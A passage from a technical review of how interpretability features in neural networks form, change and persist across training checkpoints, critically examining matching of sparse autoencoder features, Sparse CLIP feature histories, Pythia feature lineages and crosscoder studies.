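The independent search has the opposite weakness, since it returns the highest of 960 correlations and some of them will be high by chance. For unrelated features, the highest would typically be about 0.01 on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and about 0.06 on Mixed 10's 2,700. On Mixed 10, it can be far higher for features that are rarely active. For example, two features that are each active on three of the 2,700 pictures, and share one of them, have a correlation of 0.33.

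The threshold doesn't filter out such matches, because it is relative to the feature's best score elsewhere. If that score is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so even a very weak resemblance can count as part of the feature's history.

Shared subject matter probably causes more false matches than chance does. A feature for floppy ears and a feature for wet noses both respond to dogs, so their profiles correlate across ImageNet. If the network loses the first and later learns the second, the search may wrongly match the two as one feature that lasted. A useful baseline would shuffle each profile's values among images of the same class. This keeps the preference for dogs but removes any finer agreement, so only scores well above the baseline would indicate the same feature.

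Järve and colleagues report no such null comparison. They compare their maps with CKA, which measures how similar two whole sets of activations are, and they follow one feature through several checkpoints to confirm that its matches all respond to tube-like objects. This example is helpful, but it can't show how often unrelated features would match.

Other studies correct for choosing the best match. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons in language models trained from different random seeds. They took each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in another model and subtracted its best correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model still scored above 0.5. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies this correction at successive checkpoints. In vision, *Characterizing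 universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measures how widely models share their representations. Trained networks score 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for raw pixels.

A best-match search can also assign the same successor to several features, while one-to-one matching can't. This problem may matter less, since the sets of matched features overlapped by 98% when *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two rules on SAEs that started from different seeds. However, that comparison used the features' directions, and one-to-one matching doesn't correct for chance either.

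Matching can also underestimate continuity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse a feature that splits into several, each active on a different subset of the pictures that activated the original (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*). The cosine similarity between the original's activation profile and each part's is 0.71 if the feature splits into two equal parts and 0.5 if it splits into four. Matching the feature to a single successor would make it appear to fade, although its parts together still respond to every picture it did.

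They also prove that activation profiles and decoder directions can disagree. Two features can have identical profiles and perpendicular directions, or the same direction and profiles that never overlap. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found an SAE feature whose direction matched a known feature's with a cosine of 0.92 but which never became active when that known feature appeared alone. Comparing activation profiles avoids mistaking such features for each other, but it doesn't measure what a feature does to the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the network is linear, the similarity of two features' effects is the similarity of their profiles multiplied by how well their effects on the output align. If the profile similarity is 0.9 and the alignment is 0.2, the similarity of their effects is only 0.18. A feature for stripes could therefore respond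 to the same pictures at epochs 50 and 250 but support "zebra" at one and "tiger" at the other.

### Sparse CLIP: features with a permanent index

Building sparse features into the model removes the need to match separate dictionaries. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse CLIP* for CLIP, a model of pictures and captions. They widened its final layer 72-fold, to 55,296 numbers, and set all negative values to zero. Each number is a feature with a permanent index, and the same features describe both pictures and text.

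In ordinary CLIP, rotating all the picture and text vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged, so a single coordinate has no special meaning. Sparse CLIP's new layer makes individual coordinates meaningful because it doesn't allow negative values, which such a rotation would generally create. But reordering the features would still leave every similarity unchanged, so the training objective doesn't tie a given feature number, such as 40397, to any particular concept.

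The researchers trained Sparse CLIP on 2.2 billion picture–caption pairs for about six epochs. In the version they analysed most closely, 0.47% of the features were active on average. This version matched an ordinary CLIP model's average accuracy of 75.1% on six classification tests, but was worse at finding the right picture for a caption. The researchers named each feature by finding which of 98,619 words and 80,000 pictures activated it most. They compared the top words and pictures after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training.

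After 1%, or about 130 million pairs, most features already responded to both pictures and words, much as in the finished model. The features were active about ten times as often, though, and some had quite different meanings:

- Feature 40397 responded first to beards ("goatee"), then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.
- Feature 38195 began with a variety of sports pictures, narrowed to football, and ended with Lionel Messi.
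- Feature 10884 went from eye make-up to conjunctivitis.
- One feature responded to red fruits and an assortment of creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to dog roses, while still responding to their hips.

These are selected examples. Qin and colleagues do not report how many of the 55,296 features changed meaning, and they leave open whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise.

### One index, several meanings

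When feature 40397 switched from Gosling to Beckham, another feature began to represent Gosling. If we identify features by their index, two features changed their meaning, which is the more useful description for explaining what training did to a particular set of weights. If we identify them by their activation profile, the Gosling feature moved to a new index, which is more useful for explaining what the model could recognise. An unchanged index therefore doesn't show that the network kept the same pattern.

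Five checkpoints are too few to show whether the two changes happened exactly "at the same time". The third and fourth checkpoints are 20% of the training run apart, and the fourth and fifth are 70% apart. Between checkpoints, there may have been a period when both features responded to Gosling, or when neither did.

The change may also have been less complete than the labels suggest. All three labels of feature 40397 fit pictures of bearded men. Since features were active much more often early in training, this one may have responded to Beckham from the start, along with many other men, and later stopped responding to most of the others. A list of the strongest words and pictures would miss this, as ConceptEvo's top ten pictures can. To tell whether the feature narrowed or was replaced, researchers could correlate its full activation profile at 30% of training with its own final profile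 and with the final profiles of all the other features, using the same corrections for chance as for the ViT.

The conjunctivitis feature raises a different difficulty because its words changed more than its pictures did. Its strongest words came to be about conjunctivitis, but it still responded to some pictures of eye make-up. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle to tell make-up from inflamed eyes. A researcher who looked only at the words would record a complete change of meaning and miss the much greater continuity in the pictures.

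Sparse CLIP makes it easy to measure reliance as well. The similarity between a picture and a caption is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are their feature activations and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of those vectors. Each product divided by the lengths is exactly what one feature contributes to the match. If feature 40397 supplied 0.02 of a similarity of 0.30 between a photograph of Beckham and his name at one checkpoint, and 0.15 at a later one, the model would have come to rely on it much more for that match. Qin and colleagues tested influence only in the finished model. They connected it to a language model that describes pictures, and setting the strongest features for a picture's correct label to zero moved the descriptions away from that label. Computing the contributions at all five checkpoints would show when Beckham's feature began to matter, which its lists of words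 and pictures can't, because the values in its published history are rescaled at each stage.

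## Pythia: births, deaths and survival of language-model features

Most language models have no layer like Sparse CLIP's, where every feature keeps the same index throughout training, so researchers have to link SAE features from one checkpoint to the next. They often use Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per model.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, started each SAE from the previous one so that features kept the same index. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE for every checkpoint and matched the features afterwards. They concluded from the resulting log of births and deaths that about 50 features, most of them present after 1% of training, form a scaffold around which the rest of the model develops.

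### An earlier history, with linked SAEs

Xu and colleagues trained their first SAE on the untrained network, using 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then continued training the same SAE on each successive checkpoint, using 5 to 15 million tokens per checkpoint. Each feature therefore kept its index, and they could read the texts that activated it most at each stage.

In Pythia-410M, some features responded to a single word, such as "century", from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. Other features narrowed during training. One feature initially responded to "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training its strongest examples were all about companies.

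To measure how well a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 text positions that activated it most in the finished model. At each checkpoint, they computed the average similarity between the model's activations at these positions and subtracted the average for random positions. For example, if the first average rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the random average falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the measure rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Single-word features scored high from the beginning, while concept features started low, rose and levelled off. Because the positions come from the finished model, the measure can't be used to study patterns that training later discarded, a limitation it shares with I2X.

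Many decoder directions kept drifting after the feature's meaning had settled, even though starting an SAE from its predecessor's weights should, if anything, make directions look too stable. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall progression. This supports the general trend but not the history of any particular feature. They say that strictly tracking the earliest features isn't feasible, partly because features merge and shift.

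### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). They trained a separate SAE for each of four layers at every checkpoint. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer's activations had dimensions, or 49,152 features for the smaller model, and only 32 could be active at a time.

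They recorded every feature's activation profile over the same 20,000 tokens and counted a feature as alive if it was active on at least 0.5% of them, or 100 tokens. This threshold is well above the average of 0.065%, which follows from having 32 of 49,152 features active at a time. In layer 2 of the finished Pythia-160M, 908 features met it. The study therefore covers unusually broad features, and a "birth" may be an existing narrow feature that became broad enough to count.

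To link two checkpoints, Stecher and colleagues correlated the activation profiles and used the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose there are two old features and two new ones:

| | New feature C | New feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Old feature B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.5, so the algorithm chooses these pairs, even though A resembles C more than it resembles D. One-to-one matching can therefore assign a feature its second-best match.

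Stecher and colleagues accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. They counted an old feature without an accepted partner as a death, and a new feature without one as a birth. A chain of accepted pairs is a *lineage*. Since each layer has its own SAEs, a feature that migrated to another layer, as some did in the vision transformer, would be counted as a death in one layer and a birth in another.

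A split can look the same way. Suppose an old feature responds to 400 tokens, all contrast words such as "however". At the next checkpoint, one new feature responds to connecting words at the start of a sentence, and another to connecting words after a comma. Each is active on 400 tokens, including 160 of the original 400, with no overlap between the two sets of 160. If activations are simply 1 or 0, each new feature's correlation with the old one is

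(160/20,000 − 0.02 × 0.02) / (0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.39.

Both new features fall below the cut-off, so the log records one death and two births, although together they cover 80% of the tokens that activated the old feature. If a feature split cleanly into two halves, both would pass the cut-off, and the log would record one survivor and one birth.

### When the SAE changes and the model does not

The most serious objection to this log is that separate SAEs can learn different features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Only 42% of the features had a close counterpart in the other SAE. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

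Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and decoder directions to match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This test is different from a profile correlation of 0.5 and probably stricter, so we can't infer from their result that 58% of the deaths in Stecher and colleagues' log are false. But they also found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows, rises with longer training, and is lower for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Stecher and colleagues used this kind of SAE, with large dictionaries and very little training.

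Their settings imply about 256,000 training tokens per SAE, but an appendix gives 128,000. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data SAEs need to learn reproducible features by comparing SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For an SAE of a similar type on Pythia-160M, only 1.7% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 14.9% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the same features.

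Restricting the log to broad features should help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports on 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random starting weights. Features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the share of irreproducible features fell but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

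In the same GPT-2 experiments, irreproducible features occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they aren't pure noise. But each SAE divided that region differently, and a matching method would count a different division of the same region as feature deaths and births.

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with new initialisations, three for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and with an SAE trained on more data. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, and in every run at least 70% of them were already broad early on. These checks support the totals, but the 50 or so long-lived features in one run could differ from those in another.

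A more direct control would train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and match them by the same rule. Every unmatched feature would then be a false death or birth. If 60% of features matched in this control and 45% matched between two successive checkpoints, the true survival rate would be closer to 45/60, or 75%. *Learning to Read Out (2026)* avoided matching by fitting one dictionary jointly to many checkpoints of Pythia-160M's output weights.

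### The first thousand steps

According to Stecher and colleagues, the birth rate per training step falls about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and another 10-fold afterwards. Their checkpoints can't show a fall *within* the first 1,000 steps, because there are none between steps 0 and 1,000. Their event table does allow a comparison between intervals. It counts a birth once for every sample token on which the new feature is active:

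| Interval in Pythia-160M | Transitions between checkpoints | Births | Births per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 |
| Steps 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 17 |
| Steps 10,000–143,000 | 4 | 91,000 | 0.7 |

By this count, the rate per step falls 75-fold from the first interval to the second. But the second interval is nine times as long, so if SAE noise produced the same number of false births at every transition, dividing by the number of steps would by itself make the rate fall nine-fold. The raw count falls about eight-fold, which is still a large drop and better evidence that early training is unusual.

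The first transition is hard to interpret because it starts from an untrained network. In the GPT-2 experiments, few SAE features were reproducible when the model was randomly initialised. Some features counted as born by step 1,000 may therefore simply have lacked a stable counterpart to match. Even so, more than a third of the features that became long-lived in Pythia-160M, and 31% in Pythia-410M, were already weakly active at step 0. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that single-word features exist from the start.

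Breadth at step 1,000 was strongly associated with survival. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Broad features may really last longer, but an SAE also has more examples to learn them from. In 256,000 tokens, a feature active on 5% of tokens has 12,800 examples, and one active on 0.5% has 1,280.

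### Persistent carriers

Stecher and colleagues call a lineage a *persistent carrier* if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Thirty-seven of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were present by step 1,000, when Pythia-160M was still poor at predicting text.

Carriers appear early partly because of how they are defined. A lineage that is present at four checkpoints must begin by step 40,000, so no feature born in the last 70% of training can qualify. Stecher and colleagues argue that the threshold doesn't drive the result, because a stricter one makes the carriers even earlier. Requiring presence at all six checkpoints leaves 37 carriers, all of which were present at step 1,000. But step 1,000 is one of the six, so the stricter definition guarantees this result. It would be more informative to compare how often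 features born in different intervals last for the next three checkpoints.

In Pythia-160M, no carriers came from layer 11, the last one studied. The number of active features there fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. The activations themselves became concentrated in far fewer directions over this period. By the end of training, replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing it with an average. An SAE trained on 1.28 million tokens did little better and had 38 active features instead of 37.

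The model's overall prediction error kept falling while large numbers of features appeared to die. A feature's death in the log is therefore weak evidence that the model lost an ability. The model may have stored the same information in a form that this SAE couldn't separate into features.

The collapse also affects the claim that carriers "recruit" later features. Stecher and colleagues drew links from broader features to narrower ones whose active tokens they partly cover, then measured the share of active features that could be reached from a carrier. In Pythia-160M, this share rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. The largest jump, from 45% to 62%, came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly because of layer 11. The number within reach rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. Pythia-410M showed a similar overall rise,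 from 23% to 53%, without a comparable collapse. In both models, the links show overlap in what features respond to, but they don't establish that an early feature caused a later one to form.

### Removing the carriers

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the carriers by ablating all of them at once, across all four layers. They compared this with ablating two other groups of features, each about as large. *Non-persistent roots* are similarly broad features that contain the firing patterns of at least ten others but have shorter recorded histories. *Leaves* contain no other feature's pattern and were chosen to match the carriers in layer and firing rate.

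The table gives the rise in prediction error, in nats, beyond the error caused by the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, with 95% intervals. A rise of 0.90 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls to about 40% of its previous value.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
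| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap widely. If we treat the two estimates as independent, their difference of 0.33 nats has an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.82, so persistence may have made no difference. The paper doesn't give a paired comparison, which could be more precise because the estimates probably share the same 32 chunks of test text. Another concern is that the baseline may include the failed reconstruction of layer 11, which would mean the ablations were done on an already damaged model.

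Stecher and colleagues describe the gap between carriers and leaves in Pythia-160M as about 91-fold. This ratio means very little, because the loss from removing leaves is indistinguishable from zero and the estimate is slightly negative. The difference of 0.91 nats describes the gap better. In Pythia-410M, the ratio is only about 2.

The evidence that the carriers matter more than either comparison group is much clearer in the larger model. But in that model, removing leaves did more damage than removing non-persistent roots, and the intervals don't overlap. A feature therefore isn't important just because it contains many other features' patterns, which is hard to reconcile with a hierarchy in which the broad features at the top matter most.

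In Pythia-160M, 32 carriers had reasonably clear meanings, such as words that introduce a contrast. Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). The other 19 responded to features of the text such as encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and HTML separators. Removing those raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Stecher and colleagues write that the scaffold result holds even without these byte-level features. That may be true of the carriers' long histories, but by these estimates almost none of the measured load remains without them. The wide interval for the 19 would also fit a loss increase concentrated in a few chunks of unusual text.

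Even the clear result in Pythia-410M doesn't show that a long history makes a feature important. Suppose the model stops changing after step 1,000, and an SAE finds feature A 95% of the time and feature B 50% of the time. The chance of finding the feature at all five later checkpoints is then 77% for A and 3% for B. A would look long-lived and B short-lived, although neither had changed.

Reproducible features also tend to matter more within a single model. In the GPT-2 experiments, removing features that reappeared in almost every SAE damaged predictions far more than removing four times as many irreproducible ones. The larger effect of ablating carriers could therefore reflect how easily SAEs find them. Researchers could test this by training several SAEs on the final checkpoint and comparing carriers with equally reproducible non-carriers.

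### Firing patterns settle before directions

By step 1,000, the carriers' activation profiles were already highly correlated with their final ones. But their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to the final directions, and approached them over the rest of training. So *when* a feature is active seems to settle long before *what it adds* to the activations.

Stecher and colleagues' matching rule favours this result, because a lineage survives only if its profiles stay similar, however much its direction changes. Matching by direction would have favoured stable directions instead. But Xu and colleagues used a tracking method with the opposite bias and also found that directions drift after meanings settle, so the two studies together make a stronger case than either does alone.

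Stecher and colleagues then tested whether the later change in direction matters. In the finished model's SAEs, they replaced each carrier's decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. This *transplant* raised the error by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, more than removing the carriers did.

Geometry can explain why an old direction might be worse than none. Suppose a feature should add a vector of length 1. Setting it to zero leaves a squared error of 1. Replacing it with a vector of the same length, at cosine *c* to the correct one, gives a squared error of 2 − 2*c*. If the old direction is unrelated to the new one, *c* is about 0 and the error is 2, because the correct vector is missing *and* a wrong one has taken its place. The transplant does less damage than removal only when *c* exceeds 0.5. (The paper describes its ablation both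 as setting features to zero and as replacing them with their average, so this comparison is approximate.)

The test shows that the old directions don't work in the finished model, but it doesn't show that each carrier had to learn a better one. Training may have rotated the whole activation space, as the concept directions in *Capsule Lens* rotated by broadly similar amounts. A transplanted direction would then fail even if the carrier's relation to every other feature had stayed the same. Rotating the old directions into the new coordinates before transplanting them would distinguish these explanations. Transplanting random directions would show whether the old ones retained any useful information.

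Stecher and colleagues conclude that the calibration of directions accounts for most of the carriers' load. Transplanting only the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. In both models, the two transplants together raised the loss much more than removing the carriers did, so their effects can't be read as shares of one total.

### Predicting which features will last

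If firing patterns settle early, they might show which features will become carriers. To predict this, Stecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six properties of the features at step 1,000. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, so it ranked a random future carrier above a random other feature about four times in five. The best predictors were how broadly a feature was active and how many other features' patterns it contained.

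The classifier is much less useful for finding individual carriers, because they are so rare. Only 37 of the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M were future carriers. The 37 features with the highest scores included 4 of them, about nine times as many as expected by chance. The top 370 included about 17.

Stecher and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.76 when they trained the classifier on the other layers of Pythia-160M and tested it on layer 11. But layer 11 has no carriers, and an AUC can't be calculated without positive cases, so the test must have used a different definition or contained an error.

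The main results show that a feature's early breadth predicts a long recorded history, but they don't yet distinguish features that the model keeps from features that SAEs easily rediscover. Applying the classifier to pairs of SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would help distinguish them. If the classifier were equally good at predicting which features reappear in those pairs, its success would be little evidence about training.

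## Crosscoders: one set of features fitted to many checkpoints

Matching features between separately trained SAEs can produce false feature births and deaths. A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints, so each feature keeps the same index across them. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used them to compare two or three checkpoints of a language model at a time, and Ge and colleagues compared 32.

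### One code, many decoders

For a token x in its context, let a_c(x) be the model's activations at checkpoint c. The crosscoder turns the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations, the *shared code*:

f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b).

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c. The vector b is an offset, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. A separate decoder D_c then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the shared code:

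â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c.

Feature i therefore has one activation per input, f_i(x), but a different decoder direction d_ci at each checkpoint. Training minimises

Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_ci‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the crosscoder to use few features. The penalty includes the decoder norm ‖d_ci‖, the length of the decoder direction. Without it, the crosscoder could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave every reconstruction unchanged.

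The decoder norm also shows how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its norms at three checkpoints are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 3. Where the model lacks the pattern, a nonzero norm would only increase the error and the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero.

Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation with linear probes. For each feature and checkpoint, they used a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. Probe error was lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two. This is good evidence because the probes don't use the decoder. But the correlation is an average, so the pattern could still be readable at some checkpoints where the norm is near zero.

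Only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, as *Learning to Read Out* points out. Norms of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 with an activation of 10 give the same reconstructions as norms of 2, 10 and 5 with an activation of 1, and the same penalty, which depends only on the product of activation and norm. A feature with a higher curve is therefore not necessarily more important. Dividing each curve by its maximum removes the arbitrary scale.

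Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3. With raw norms, the feature in the example would have a lifetime of two checkpoints on one scale and three on the other.

Even the shape of a feature's norm curve over training can change for reasons outside the feature. Ge and colleagues rescale activations to the same average length at every checkpoint. If a feature keeps adding a vector of length 1 while the whole activation grows from length 10 to 20, this rescaling halves the feature's norm. In a GPT-2 model, large signals for word position made other features look weak early in training for the same reason. Growth elsewhere in the activations could also explain some of the gradual decay that Ge and colleagues observe in early features.

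### Choosing checkpoints where something changed

Bayazit and colleagues studied roughly billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, focusing on subject–verb agreement. Each test item is the beginning of a sentence with a correct and a wrong continuation, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has".

The checkpoints were chosen by looking for jumps in accuracy and for drops in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and its activations changed sharply over the same period. Its selected checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. OLMo's accuracy levelled off at around 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing long afterward, so a checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was included.

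This selection captures the large early changes but gives little information about when later ones happened. In Pythia, almost 99% of training lies between the last two selected checkpoints.

Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens. Replacing Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions raised the prediction error by 0.03 nats at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore leaves out a substantial part of what the finished model uses.

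### From ablation to RelIE

The *indirect effect* of a feature is the change in the model's preference for the wrong verb when the feature is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues measure this preference as

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct).

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2 and "has" 0.05, so m is −1.39. If ablating a feature changes both to 0.1, m rises to 0, and the indirect effect is 1.39. A positive effect means the feature was helping the model favor "have" over "has".

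Ablating thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects with *integrated gradients*. This method computes the slope of m with respect to each feature's activation at ten points between zero and the actual value, then multiplies the average slope by the change in activation that ablation would cause. For example, if m = −f² and the activation f is 2, ablation raises m by 4. The slope at f = 2 alone would give an estimate of 8, and the ten-point average gives 3.6.

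The *relative indirect effect*, or RelIE, is a feature's effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints, ignoring signs:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|.

RelIE shows when a feature matters most, but not how much it matters. For example, effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 add up to 1, so the RelIE values are also 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature with effects of 0.0002, 0.0068 and 0.0030, which add up to 0.01, has the same RelIE values even though it hardly affects the verb.

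Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by annotating only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and setting effects below 0.1 to zero. But the 0.1 cut-off can make a feature look specific to one checkpoint. Effects of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.09 at three checkpoints would give RelIE values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 without the cut-off, and 0, 1 and 0 with it.

RelIE also doesn't show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature with an effect of −0.5 at one checkpoint and +0.5 at another has a RelIE of 0.5 for each checkpoint, as does a feature that helped equally at both. RelIE alone therefore can't identify trusted evidence, which has to keep supporting the same output.

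The model's growing confidence can also distort RelIE values. If all effects double between two checkpoints because the model's predictions become more decisive, every feature gets a RelIE of one third at the first checkpoint and two thirds at the second, even though none has become more important relative to the others. Publishing the signed effects and the model's total preference for the correct verb alongside RelIE would deal with all of these problems.

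### From word pieces to grammatical categories

The researchers described each selected feature without seeing its RelIE values. Early features in Pythia often responded to particular words or word endings, and later ones to broader categories:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
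| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs ("performance") | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model that has learned only word endings must treat "scientists" and "students" separately, while a model with a detector for plural nouns can use it for both. But the trend is less consistent than it looks in this table. Of the nine features listed as specific to the final checkpoint, two respond to line breaks, three respond to names, and one has no clear meaning.

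OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. In BLOOM, some early features worked in only one language, such as a detector for English main verbs, while later features were more often shared across languages. By the last checkpoint, languages had more of their ten most important features in common, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer features with them, and most of those were for punctuation and brackets. This may be because Hindi has more complex agreement rules or because it made up only about 2% of the training data.

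Bayazit and colleagues tested RelIE by ablating the ten most important features for each task one at a time. They compared the ratio of the damage at two checkpoints with RelIE and with RelDec, an older measure that uses decoder norms in place of effects. The average rank correlations were:

| Model | RelIE | RelDec |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| OLMo | 0.952 | 0.843 |

The difference was largest for one agreement task in Pythia between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where RelIE scored 0.934 and RelDec 0.316. Between OLMo's checkpoints at 4 and 33 billion tokens, RelDec did slightly better on average. Because RelIE is built from estimates of the same ablations, its high scores mainly show that integrated gradients are a good substitute for running those ablations. They don't show whether a feature is the same pattern at both checkpoints.

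### A turning point around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders that give a much finer timeline. They used 32 checkpoints each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including 20 per model from before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two courses. *Initialisation features* were present in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. *Emergent features* mostly began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually.

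The researchers also found the turning point in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model. It still appeared when they used different text or only 16 checkpoints, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training run or one selection of checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues also report that, around step 1,000, most features' directions became nearly perpendicular to what they had been before. But these statistics cover emergent features, whose decoder norms are close to zero before then. A feature's direction is not informative before the feature exists, so the result may just restate that the features were new. The slower rotation afterwards is easier to interpret, because by then the features are clearly present.

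Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appears at step 1,000 must last almost to the end to pass 60%. These features were far more stable than those Stecher and colleagues found in Pythia-160M by matching separate SAEs. The two methods have opposite biases, since unstable SAEs break up a feature's history while a shared code favours patterns that stay the same.

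More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was modest. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for features with known roles. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features, which help to continue repeated sequences, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads rely on information about previous tokens.

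Ge and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much each feature contributed to performance on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns became important first, then features for the phrase between subject and verb and for the end of that phrase. The feature that contributed most changed several times during training, so how the model solved the task partly changed too.

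Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked features disrupted agreement, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Random sets of the same size had much less effect. In a harder task, which requires the model to work out who receives an object, the top features were necessary but could not restore performance alone. The ranking averages each feature's score over all checkpoints, so it can miss a feature that was important only briefly.

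### Statistics first, features later?

Prediction error falls quickly before most features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose two stages to explain this. In the *statistical learning* stage, the model learns how often each token occurs and which tokens follow each other. In the *feature learning* stage, it improves further by forming new features. As evidence, they found that early in training the model's predictions came close to the real frequencies of single tokens and pairs, and its error was near the minimum that such frequencies allow.

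A measure of how features share space also changed around the turning point. Ge and colleagues calculate the dimensionality of feature i at a checkpoint as

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (u_i · d_j)²,

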